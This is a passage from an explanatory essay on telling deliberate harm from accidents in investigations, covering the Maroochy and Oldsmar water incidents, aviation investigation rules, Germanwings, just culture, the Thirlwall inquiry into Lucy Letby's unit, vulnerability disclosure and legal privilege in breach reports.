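In early 2000, a new system for controlling sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped, alarms did not reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the council's water and sewage systems, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. This was a reasonable first guess about a new system. But after the contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled the software, the settings kept changing in ways that the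 system could not have produced on its own.

At first the engineers could not check who was sending commands, because the system kept no log of its radio traffic. Hunter Watertech began recording the traffic in early February, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). An employee of the company, Mr Yager, noticed that the messages causing trouble seemed to come from pumping station 14. He visited the station, found no sign of tampering and changed its identification number to 3. Bad messages from a faulty station would now carry the number 3, while those from somebody impersonating it would probably still carry the number 14.

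On 16 March, Yager found a false station 14 on the network. He blocked it briefly, but the intruder then used station number 1 instead. Ten days later a pumping station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped during the attacks, according to Abrams and Weiss.

The intruder was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech until he resigned in December 1999. The council had since refused him a job. Police had him under surveillance by 23 April, when they stopped his car and found a laptop, a radio and one of Hunter Watertech's pump controllers. A stock check might have revealed earlier that the controller was missing.

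The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. The wrong diagnosis explains only part of these costs, since the overflow on 26 March came after Yager had shown that a person was responsible. The engineers could not tell from this who the attacker was or how to stop them.

Investigators who prove that somebody attacked a system still have to establish which faults that person caused. At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or council employees could have caused some of the messages. Expert witnesses agreed that maintenance staff had sent some similar messages, but said the staff had been trying to repair the damage. The jury convicted him on 30 counts. An appeal court set aside six of the convictions in 2002 but left his two-year sentence in place, according to Queensland Judgments.

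The council's water service had its own reason to want the faults classed as an attack. The journalist Michael Crawford reports that the service told the authorities about the suspected hacking because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it. The suspicion was correct, but an organisation that had made a mistake could make the same claim. A regulator therefore needs evidence that does not come only from the victim, such as police findings or logs kept by someone else.

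### The reported attack at Oldsmar

Investigators may have mistaken an accident for an attack at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021, an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls acidity, jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and quickly changed it back. Within days, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told a press conference that "somebody hacked into the system", according to FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago could have been*.

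The sheriff's office, the FBI and the Secret Service all responded. Two years later Al Braithwaite, who had been city manager at the time, said the FBI had concluded "it didn't happen". He said the operator praised for catching the change had probably caused it by banging on the keyboard.

The FBI's own statement was more cautious. The bureau told FOX 13 that it "was not able to confirm" that the event "was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion". This does not rule out an intrusion, and the statement does not mention an employee. ABC Action News nevertheless reported that both Braithwaite and the FBI thought an employee was the likely cause. The sheriff's office said its case was still open.

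When the sheriff spoke, investigators had not confirmed how an outsider could have got in. Early reports named the remote-access program TeamViewer, but nobody confirmed this, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares security warnings among water companies, suggested early on that someone might have made the change by mistake, meaning to enter 110 but failing to delete two zeros left over from the old value.

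Officials had good reason to quickly warn other plants, which might have been at risk from the same attacker. But they could have said in the warning that they did not yet know the cause.

Nobody was hurt at Oldsmar, and officials said other safeguards would have stopped the water from reaching customers. The city went through a four-month federal investigation that included a grand jury subpoena. National officials also cited the case when arguing for a $1 billion cybersecurity grant programme and for new rules on water companies. Those policies may still be sensible, because investigators found weaknesses such as an operating system that Microsoft no longer supported. But if the cause was a typing error, better passwords would not prevent another. A limit on how much lye the software will accept would help against both errors and attacks, provided an intruder could not change it.

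The operator kept his job because he had reported the event properly. According to Braithwaite, the operator had originally described it as a non-event and probably did not realise what he had done.

### Why most suspicious shutdowns are still faults

It is tempting to conclude from Petro Rabigh that investigators should suspect an attack whenever something stops without explanation. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a group of companies has 1,000 unexplained shutdowns, of which five are attacks. A quick check of the network logs flags 90% of attacks and 5% of faults. On average, the results would be:

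| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Faults | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| All shutdowns | 54.25 | 945.75 | 1,000 |

About 54 shutdowns are flagged, but only four or five are attacks, so a company that announced an attack after every flag would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. Faults are so much more common than attacks that they make up most of the flags even if only a small share of them are wrongly flagged.

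The check is still useful because a flag raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to about 8%, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.05%. If a full forensic investigation costs $50,000, looking into every flagged shutdown costs about $2.7 million, or $600,000 for each attack found. That may be too much for a bottling plant but well worth paying for a refinery that handles toxic gas.

These figures assume that attackers don't disguise their attacks as faults, but many do. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Triton malware disguised itself as the program engineers use to read the safety system's logs. Suppose the attackers in the example learn what the check looks for, and it now flags only 20% of attacks. The companies still have about 51 flagged shutdowns to investigate, but only one is an attack, and the other four attacks go unnoticed.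 Finding that one attack costs about $2.5 million. The companies would also record one attack instead of the previous four or five, so managers might conclude that the threat had fallen and spend less on looking for it.

If attackers imitate faults perfectly, the check flags 5% of attacks and 5% of faults, so a flagged shutdown is no more likely to be an attack than an unflagged one.

With the original figures, running a second, equally accurate check on the flagged shutdowns would leave six or seven still flagged, of which about four would be attacks. But this works only if the two checks make independent mistakes. An intruder who can edit the logs may defeat every check that relies on them, just as one workstation could disable both protective layers in the earlier example. A second check is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as a copy of the logs on a separate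 system or a test like Yager's that the intruder does not know about.

### When safety investigators call the police

Aviation has rules for cases where investigators suspect intent but cannot yet prove it. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which covers accident investigation, deals with "unlawful interference", a term that includes hijacking, sabotage and giving false information that endangers an aircraft. If the investigator in charge learns or suspects that such an act was involved, they must immediately take steps to inform the aviation security authorities of the countries concerned. *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, a set of ICAO training slides, adds that the investigator does not need to be certain. In the slides' sample procedure for a fictional country, the forms and approvals could take up to three hours, even though Annex 13 requires immediate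 action.

ICAO's guidance says that the safety investigation should continue after the security authorities have been told, run in parallel with any judicial investigation, and produce a final report.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, and its work normally takes priority over that of other federal agencies. U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* sets two thresholds for suspected crime:

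- If a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it suspects an intentional criminal act, the NTSB must take the steps needed to preserve the evidence.
- If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such an act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI.

The NTSB assumes that a crash was an accident unless there is evidence of intent. If the FBI takes priority, the NTSB may continue its own investigation. According to NTSB slides (2022), the agency then supports the criminal investigation as a technical expert, and releasing information to the public becomes complicated.

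This assumption makes sense when attacks are rare, as long as somebody collects the evidence that could overturn it. It also makes sense to set a lower threshold for preserving evidence than for calling in the police. In the invented example, asking the police to take over the investigation of all 54 flagged shutdowns would usually be a mistake, but saving the logs and the controllers' memory would take little effort. At Petro Rabigh, a rule like this might have preserved what was in the processors in June.

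The hand-over is harder on witnesses. Suppose a mechanic tells the NTSB about forgetting to tighten a bolt, and a week later the FBI takes over because it suspects sabotage. The law requires the agencies to exchange appropriate information about the accident, so the FBI may learn what the mechanic said, and it can also question the mechanic directly. A lawyer would probably advise the mechanic to say as little as possible from then on, even if the mistake was honest and the safety investigators still need to understand it.

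Witnesses in American accident investigations have little confidentiality. JD Supra's *Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews* explains that the NTSB publishes transcripts or summaries of interviews online under the witness's name, and that knowingly giving false testimony is a crime even if it is not given under oath. ICAO protects voluntary safety reports more strongly, but makes an exception where the facts suggest a crime. An honest witness can therefore lose protection because investigators suspect someone else, and may not know when speaking whether this will happen.

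### What investigators learned from Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the strengthened door prevented the captain from getting back in and possibly saving the aircraft.

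The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, established within two months that the descent was intentional. Because the person responsible was dead, a purely criminal inquiry might have had little left to do. But *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) states that the sole objective of BEA investigations is to improve safety, separately from any judicial action over blame. The BEA therefore went on to ask how a pilot with a severe mental disorder had been able to fly, and reviewed how countries around the world certify pilots as medically fit, according to its *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016).

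Lubitz had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009. A medical waiver allowed him to fly afterwards, but it would become invalid if the depression returned. Euronews (2016) reports that his symptoms returned in December 2014 and that a private doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. The doctors who knew about his illness did not tell the aviation authorities, partly because the rules on medical confidentiality were unclear. Lubitz did not tell them either, because he feared losing his licence, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*.

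The BEA made 11 safety recommendations on mental health assessments, clearer rules for when doctors may break confidentiality, and support programmes for pilots. None of them required knowing exactly why Lubitz chose to kill his passengers.

The recommendations can work against each other. If doctors report more pilots, the authorities may find a dangerous one sooner, but other pilots may avoid seeing a doctor. According to the Daily Herald, the BEA acknowledged that privacy and public safety are hard to balance and said it did not want to stigmatise depression. Support programmes address part of the problem, because a pilot who expects help and a possible return to work has less reason to hide an illness. A similar argument supports non-punitive reporting of mistakes, but here the aim is also to prevent deliberate harm.

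## What does just culture do with deliberate harm?

The BEA had enough evidence to establish that the Germanwings co-pilot crashed the plane on purpose, but an employer investigating a harmful act often has much less. The person responsible may say it was a mistake, and just culture calls for punishing destructive acts but not honest mistakes. Safety specialists have written several tests to help managers apply this rule.

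### Sorting unsafe acts

James Reason, a British psychologist, set out the best-known test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Suppose that a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of insulin. A manager using Reason's flow chart would work through these questions in order:

1. Did the nurse intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage or something similar, and the test ends here.
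2. Had the nurse taken an unauthorised substance? If so, the manager checks whether a medical condition explains it.
3. Did the nurse knowingly break a safety procedure? This may be reckless if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Otherwise the fault lies largely with the organisation.
4. Would a similarly qualified colleague probably have done the same in that situation? Reason calls this the *substitution test*. If the answer is no, and poor training or inexperience does not explain the error, the nurse may have been negligent.
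5. Does the nurse have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the nurse may need training or counselling, but the error is still blameless.

The first question has two parts because people often intend an action without intending its result. A nurse who misreads "4.0 units" as "40 units" intends to give 40 units but not to hurt anyone.

David Marx, an American engineer, developed a version of just culture that many hospitals use. In his version, managers should console someone who made a human error, coach someone whose behaviour was *at-risk*, and discipline someone who was reckless. At-risk behaviour means taking a risk without recognising it, or wrongly believing it is justified. For example, a nurse might skip the second check on an insulin dose because everyone on the night shift does. A reckless nurse knows the danger is serious and unjustified, and goes ahead anyway. The response depends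 on the choice and not on the outcome, so the nurse who skipped the check should get the same coaching whether or not the patient was hurt. Later versions add two more categories, for people who cause harm knowingly or on purpose.

England's National Health Service (NHS) published a just culture guide in 2018. It starts with a "deliberate harm test", in which managers consider whether the person intended any harm. If so, they may suspend the person and contact the police or a professional regulator. They should also find out why the organisation failed to protect patients. If not, they go on to consider the person's health, the procedures, what colleagues would have done and any mitigating circumstances. According to Bevan Brittan's *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), many NHS organisations now use a newer approach called "Being Fair", which covers individual conduct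 and faults in the system.

### When nobody knows the intent

These tests are much more useful for deciding how to respond to intent than for detecting it. Suppose the nurse wanted to kill the patient but claims to have misread the dose. A manager who believes the claim will conclude that the nurse meant no harm, was sober, did not knowingly break any procedure and made a mistake that a colleague could have made. The manager will therefore classify the act as a blameless error, as they would for an honest nurse.

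The tests are meant to treat staff fairly, so this is not really a fault in them. The NHS guide tells managers to use it only when they already suspect that somebody needs support or management to work safely. But the guide's first question allows only "yes" or "no", so a manager who does not know the answer has to either treat the nurse as a possible criminal or continue as if the answer were no. Continuing is far more comfortable, and it is usually correct.

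Managers also apply the tests to one act at a time. If one person repeatedly harms patients, the harm may look deliberate only when the cases are viewed together. Reason's question about earlier unsafe acts comes last, after the manager has ruled out intent, and a history of such acts leads only to training or counselling.

### What the law excludes

Legal protections for reporters have similar limits. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 bars employers from penalising staff because of a report, whether they made it or are mentioned in it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety.

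This is clear enough once an investigation has finished, but harder to apply on the day a mechanic reports seeing a colleague damage a cable. The colleague loses protection only if the damage was wilful, and the airline may want to take them off duty before it knows whether it was. Whether that counts as a penalty could depend on how long it lasts and whether the colleague keeps their pay.

In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA is not the aviation regulator, so people can report a mistake without telling the body that could take away their licence. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is the regulator, learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet these conditions:

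- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA can still record the violation. Reports about crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. NASA removes the names from other reports before adding those reports to its database. This encourages honesty, but an analyst who finds five reports of badly fitted bolts cannot tell whether the same mechanic fitted all of them.

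### The 10% estimate

Supporters of just culture often say that only about 10% of unsafe acts are culpable, so an organisation can promise not to punish the great majority. Reason wrote in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance had been judged blameless, citing a 1997 article by Marx in a maintenance publication. Later writers have applied the figure to unsafe acts in general.

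The 90% figure is weak evidence for that. Aircraft maintenance is only one kind of work, and the figure reflects people's judgments, which depend on where they draw the line between carelessness and negligence. It also covers only lapses that came to light. Sabotage successfully disguised as an honest mistake would count towards the 90%. The 10% includes both recklessness and deliberate harm, so deliberate harm must be a smaller share, but the estimate does not show how much smaller.

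The figure does support the more modest conclusion that punishing every mistake staff might report would be unfair if most of them are blameless. But managers cannot use the figure to estimate how likely it is that a particular set of unexplained deaths was deliberate.

### The doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital

The most detailed recent test of these ideas comes from the neonatal unit of a hospital in north-west England. Lucy Letby, a nurse there, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. A public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall examined how the hospital and outside bodies had responded, and published its report on 15 September 2026.

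Doctors suspected deliberate harm long before anyone told the police. According to evidence at the trial and the inquiry, three babies died on the unit in June 2015, and the consultant in charge noticed that Letby had been on duty each time. Over the next year, consultants raised concerns in emails, reviews of the deaths and meetings with managers. On 24 June 2016, after two babies from a set of triplets had died on successive days, the same consultant phoned a senior manager to ask that Letby be kept off the unit. The manager refused, and Letby worked the next day.

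In July 2016 the hospital moved Letby to a clerical job in its risk and patient safety office, the kind of department that handles incident reports. Managers then asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to review the unit, and commissioned further reports from outside doctors. Letby complained about how the hospital and the consultants had treated her, and the grievance procedure took place between September 2016 and January 2017, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*. The hospital upheld her complaint and told the consultants to apologise to her in writing. The police did not begin investigating until May 2017.

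The doctors used several channels, but none was designed to test a suspicion about a colleague. A review of deaths can look for medical causes, but its members cannot search a house or question a suspect. The formal grievance procedure produced a decision, but it treated the matter as a dispute between employees, in which the doctors who had raised the alarm were accused of behaving badly.

Yvette Cooper, the health secretary, summarised the findings to Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry found repeated failures to refer the concerns to the police and "an exercise in spin" to avoid doing so. The hospital also kept parents uninformed for years. Outside bodies did not correct these failures. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, did not consider the data or ask the right questions. The Royal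 College should have known as soon as it became involved that the police needed to be told.

### "Suspicion is enough"

Thirlwall's central criticism was that nobody at any level had used *safeguarding* procedures, the British term for arrangements that protect children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Safeguarding has a much lower threshold than a disciplinary case. Cooper quoted Thirlwall as saying "Suspicion is enough", and *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) gives a longer version, that safeguarding "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt".

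In effect, this adds the answer missing from the NHS guide's first question. If managers suspect deliberate harm but are not sure, they should protect patients first and investigate afterwards. They can move a nurse to other work for a few weeks without deciding what the nurse did. A manager who thinks they must decide that first will wait for proof, and meanwhile the nurse may still have access to the patients and the evidence.

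The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that NHS England produce a one-page Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol by 31 March 2027. A manager would have to act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it or the person raising it was unsure. Managers could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement. All staff and board members would get training on suspected deliberate harm. Every contract for work in an NHS hospital would require the employee to follow the protocol, so a manager who ignored a suspicion could be disciplined.

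The inquiry also recommended changes to incident reporting. Each hospital with a neonatal unit would name a "lead reporter" to enter the unit's data at least weekly, review the results and report to the board at least every six months, or immediately if urgent action is needed. All hospital boards would monitor every death of a baby or child, and staff would have a set way to report worrying trends to senior managers. Forms for sudden unexpected deaths would be shorter. These changes address the weakness of reviewing events one at a time, because a rise in deaths may be visible in the data before anyone knows the cause.

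Some of the other recommendations would help whether harm is accidental or deliberate. Hospitals would use digital locks to restrict access to insulin and record who opens the store. Until those locks require biometric data, hospitals would also film the storage area and keep the recordings for at least 28 days. Parents could watch their babies through live cameras in the cots. Like the relief valve in the invented chemical plant, these measures do not require anyone to judge intent beforehand. They are less reliable than the valve, though, because an authorised nurse can open the lock, and a record of who took insulin does not show what they did with it.

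### Was "no blame" the problem?

*Thirlwall Inquiry* (Lowden, 2026) lists the NHS's "no blame" culture among the wider failings that Thirlwall highlighted. The law firm Bevan Brittan, which works with NHS organisations, interprets the report as a warning that some of them are now so focused on avoiding blame that they are reluctant to hold individuals accountable. The firm adds that the inquiry did not call for a return to punishment, and that just culture never meant an absence of accountability.

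But hospital staff were also afraid of blame. Rosie Benneyworth, interim head of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, says the Thirlwall Inquiry report was clear that staff feared repercussions and disciplinary action for raising concerns about safety (quoted in Taylor, 2026, *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report*).

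These two criticisms are compatible. Managers gave the nurse under suspicion much more benefit of the doubt than they gave the doctors who suspected her. A just culture should have protected the doctors, who were reporting a danger in good faith, and it has never protected people who cause harm deliberately. The hospital's failure is therefore better evidence against its managers' conduct than against just culture. Still, staff who have heard for years that bad outcomes come from bad systems may find it harder to consider that a colleague is causing them.

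Bevan Brittan's remedy would allow personal sanctions for more kinds of behaviour than Marx's. The firm lists human error, at-risk behaviour, reckless or intentional conduct, leadership failures and system weaknesses, and says that only human error should generally be free of personal sanctions. Marx would coach a nurse who skipped a check because the whole ward did. If that nurse expected discipline instead, the ward would probably stop reporting skipped checks, and managers would lose a warning about honest mistakes and be no better at finding murderers.

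Benneyworth proposes a safety management system that finds risks before patients are harmed. This would have helped if it had brought the rise in deaths to the board's attention sooner. But such systems usually assume that staff share the organisation's goal. A hospital that adopted one without a procedure for suspected deliberate harm could notice a rise in deaths and then spend a year looking only for faulty equipment.

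### If the convictions do not stand

Letby says she is innocent. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024. In February 2025, a panel of international experts assembled with her lawyers' help said it found no medical evidence of murder and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, is still reviewing her case.

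On 17 July 2026, the Commission told London's Metropolitan Police to make enquiries about one aspect of the original investigation. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that the police opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Officers are understood to be examining an email in which a key prosecution witness gave an account that differs from his trial evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November, citing reported clinical safety concerns about a prosecution expert, Professor Peter Hindmarsh, and alleged failures to disclose evidence. Her convictions still stood as of early December 2026.

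Thirlwall did not re-examine Letby's convictions, so some of the inquiry's findings depend on those convictions being correct. The most important of these findings is that earlier action against Letby would have saved some of the babies. If she harmed nobody, moving her would not have prevented any deaths, although an earlier investigation might have found poor care or another cause that the hospital could have corrected.

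Other findings would be true whether the cause of the deaths was murder, infection or bad treatment. Doctors told managers that a nurse might be killing babies, and managers did not use the procedure meant for such a suspicion. Parents did not get information they had a right to. Staff were afraid to speak up. The data on deaths did not lead to timely action.

The finding that the hospital should have called the police sooner also holds whether or not Letby is guilty, but the consequences of the delay differ. If she is guilty, the delay left a murderer at work. If she is innocent, an earlier police investigation might have cleared her while memories and medical samples were fresh, or it might have convicted her sooner. Acting early on suspicion protects patients only if somebody is actually harming them, and it protects an innocent suspect only if the investigation is good.

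### A separate channel for suspicion

There is a strong case for a separate channel for reporting suspected deliberate harm. A nurse who reports a colleague to their shared manager is asking the manager to believe something terrible about someone the manager may like, and to risk the hospital's reputation. An independent officer would have less reason to ignore the report. As at chemical plants, a separate channel could also protect ordinary reporting of mistakes.

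The argument does not depend on Letby's guilt. Charles Cullen, an American nurse, admitted killing 29 patients in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. He worked at several hospitals over 16 years, and some let him move on even though colleagues suspected him. New Jersey later required health professionals to report colleagues who pose an imminent danger to patients, and protected those who do so in good faith.

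The main argument against a separate channel is that most suspicions of murder will be wrong. In an invented example, 200 neonatal units each employ 40 nurses, every nurse works a quarter of the shifts, and each unit has five unexpected deaths in a year. The chance that an innocent nurse was on duty for all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Among 8,000 nurses, about eight would be present at every death in their unit by chance. A nurse who takes extra shifts and works a third of them is about four times as likely to be one of the eight. Doctors in each of those eight nurses' units would notice an alarming coincidence but would not see the many units without one.

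The doctors at Chester had other reasons for concern, including how suddenly some babies had collapsed. But courts have made this mistake before. Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, received a life sentence in 2003 after an expert calculated a one in 342 million chance that she had been present at so many incidents by coincidence. Statisticians showed that the calculation was badly flawed, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

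A channel for suspicion could also discourage honest reporting. A nurse who reports every mistake will have more incidents under their name than one who hides them, and could look more dangerous to someone looking for patterns. Staff might notice this and report less. Others could use the channel against a rival or a whistleblower. Thirlwall's protocol lets managers dismiss a concern only if it is obviously irrational or malicious, but a careful false accusation would not obviously be either. HSSIB's *Our response to the Ockenden report*, written after a separate review of maternity care, warns more broadly that "focusing on blame will not make care safer".

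A separate channel seems worth having where one person could kill several others before anyone is sure. The harm to an innocent employee can be limited if the move off the ward is short, paid and confidential, whereas a hospital cannot undo a death. But Letby spent about two years away from the ward before her arrest, which is a long time for an innocent person, or for parents, to wait for an answer. An investigator should also have to consider other explanations from the start, such as staffing, infection and the possibility that a trusted nurse gets the sickest patients. Searching the incident database for people with many reports would be a poor way to begin, because it would penalise the most honest staff.

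Nobody yet knows how well the protocol will work, since NHS England has until March 2027 to issue it. A useful measure would be whether reports of ordinary mistakes fall after it is issued, because the number of murderers found will be too small to judge it by.

### Reporting security mistakes in aviation

Groups representing pilots and air traffic controllers have asked for non-punitive reporting to cover security as well as safety. Most security lapses are honest mistakes, such as a pilot leaving a cockpit door unlocked or a controller losing the card that opens the tower. A controller who expects to be fired may spend two days looking for the card before telling anyone, and during that time whoever has it can enter the tower. An airport that promises not to punish prompt reports may learn of the loss right away and cancel the card within minutes.

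This is the usual argument for just culture, and it may be stronger for security because an attacker could already be using the weakness. But the promise of protection has to be narrower, because someone who gave the card to an accomplice could also report it lost. The airport can protect the controller from punishment for losing the card and still check when and where somebody last used it. It also needs to restrict who can read the report, as shipping companies do with their security plans.

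An organisation that protects people who report their own lapses must still decide how to treat reports about somebody else. If a controller says that a colleague has been photographing the locks, the airport should protect the controller for speaking in good faith, but it cannot promise the colleague that nothing will happen. If the airport uses one form for both kinds of report, it should explain this difference there.

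## Can organisations share lessons that attackers and courts can also use?

An airport that learns of a lost access card can cancel it without telling anyone else. But if an intruder gets into the tower because the locks still accept cancelled cards, every airport with the same locks needs to know. Sharing that warning could also help someone planning to use a stolen card. The investigators of the Canberra loadsheet error did not face this risk, because describing a typing error does not make similar errors more likely.

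Publishing a full account of an attack can lead to more attacks if too few organisations fix the vulnerability. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same vulnerable controller, and intruders attack 0.2% of them, or two plants, each month. A government agency then publishes a full account of one attack, which makes the attack easier to copy and triples the monthly rate at plants that are still vulnerable to 0.6%. If 80% of the plants fix the controller at once, the other 200 suffer 1.2 attacks a month, fewer than before. If only half fix it, the other 500 suffer three a month, more than before. Publishing reduces attacks only if more than two thirds of the plants fix the controller at once. With an accidental fault, publishing would not triple the rate, so it would help even if only a few plants acted on it.

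Even when attacks fall overall, each plant that cannot fix its controller faces three times its previous risk. These plants will often have the oldest equipment and the fewest staff.

Companies also worry about being sued. A report that a company left a known vulnerability open for six months helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but it helps customers' lawyers prove negligence. Customers who lost money have a fair claim to this information. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit may decide not to write the report.

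### Sharing with fewer people, or later

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes. MedSec skipped the private step in the St. Jude case. Finders usually set a deadline so that the manufacturer can't put off the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made 90 days a common choice. Under its 2021 policy, if the manufacturer meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing technical details so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the manufacturer gets seven days instead of 90.

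In the invented example, this raises the share of plants that can fix the controller when the details are published. It does little for people whose manufacturer will no longer repair their product, since the details become public but no patch is available to them. Other users also spend up to three months unaware of a danger that an attacker may have found independently.

Closed groups can share lessons faster. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, like the one for water companies that commented on Oldsmar, where members exchange warnings under rules about who may pass them on. Small companies may not be able to afford membership or spare anyone to read the warnings, and outside researchers and customers usually don't see them. Admitting more members would help some of those left out but make leaks more likely.

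Organisations can publish de-identified reports for anyone to read, as NASA does in its aviation database. But anonymity is easier in aviation, because so many aircraft land at a large airport each day that a report about one of them need not reveal the crew. Few banks have 100 million customers, so a detailed account of a data theft from a bank that size would probably identify it. Removing enough detail to hide the bank's identity may also remove what another bank needs to know. Customers whose data was stolen also cannot tell that an anonymous report is about them.

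Delayed publication gives investigators time to remove an intruder and warn the most exposed organisations. The public first heard of the Triton malware in December 2017, four months after the second shutdown at Petro Rabigh. During such a delay, operators who have not been warned must defend themselves without knowing what to look for.

### Blameless reviews

After an outage, many software companies hold a *blameless review*, also called a blameless postmortem. The engineers involved reconstruct what happened, explain why their actions made sense at the time and list changes that would prevent a repeat. In its published guidance, Google advises reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake, and the company then found that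 its backups did not work properly. GitLab published a detailed account that focused on the backups and procedures rather than on punishing the engineer.

Blameless reviews and just culture both encourage people to admit mistakes, but just culture requires managers to judge intent, while a blameless review assumes good faith. Assuming good faith works well for most outages, because few engineers want to break their own systems, and a working backup helps even if someone deleted the data on purpose.

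But an engineer who deleted the database on purpose could attend the review, give a plausible explanation and help choose the new safeguards. A company that holds blameless reviews therefore needs a separate way to report suspicions, and someone with the power to pause a review and preserve the logs. It also needs to tell staff in advance when a review can be paused, or the first pause will make them doubt later promises that reviews are blameless.

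A blameless review also protects engineers only from their employer. If customers sue, the company may have to hand over the written account.

### Why breached companies avoid written reports

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how American companies deal with this risk. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, with exceptions for communications made to obtain legal advice (*attorney-client privilege*) and material prepared because of an expected lawsuit (*work-product immunity*). Companies therefore often ask a law firm to hire and direct the technical investigators after a breach, hoping a court will treat the investigators' work as part of the legal advice.

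The bank Capital One failed to keep its report on a data theft confidential. In 2019 it discovered that somebody had stolen data on 100 million customers, and the next day it hired a law firm. The law firm directed an investigation by Mandiant, a security company, which wrote a report on how the bank's defences had failed and what to fix. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if it had expected no lawsuit. The court also noted that the bank had given copies to technical staff and managers, so sharing the report with people who could use it weakened the bank's claim to confidentiality.

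Schwarcz and colleagues carried out 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. The companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), *Lessons Lost*, breaks these down into 28 with lawyers, 20 with technical investigators, 16 with people in insurance and five with others. For the study's survey, which was desk research, the researchers collected the lists of approved firms that 24 insurers published in 2020, and repeated this in 2022. They interviewed lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had ties to more than two insurers. In the second stage, which focused on legal advice, they interviewed 23 lawyers and coded their answers to 24 questions.

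None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer said that the share of cases with a written report had fallen from about 75% to less than 25% since the Capital One ruling.

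Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three, a claimant in a later case can point to the other six. Several lawyers were also less likely to ask for a report when the company's security had been very poor. Written reports will therefore overrepresent well-run companies that were unlucky and leave out many of the failures that other companies most need to learn from.

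Many of the lawyers thought it was enough to tell the company the findings orally, and some said that written recommendations were often copied from a template or designed to sell further services. Investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses, and that the person who hears a briefing may soon leave the company. Investigators also said that IT staff find it harder to get funding for improvements without a document to show their managers. Both sides have a commercial interest, but the investigators' examples are convincing, and some lawyers agreed with them.

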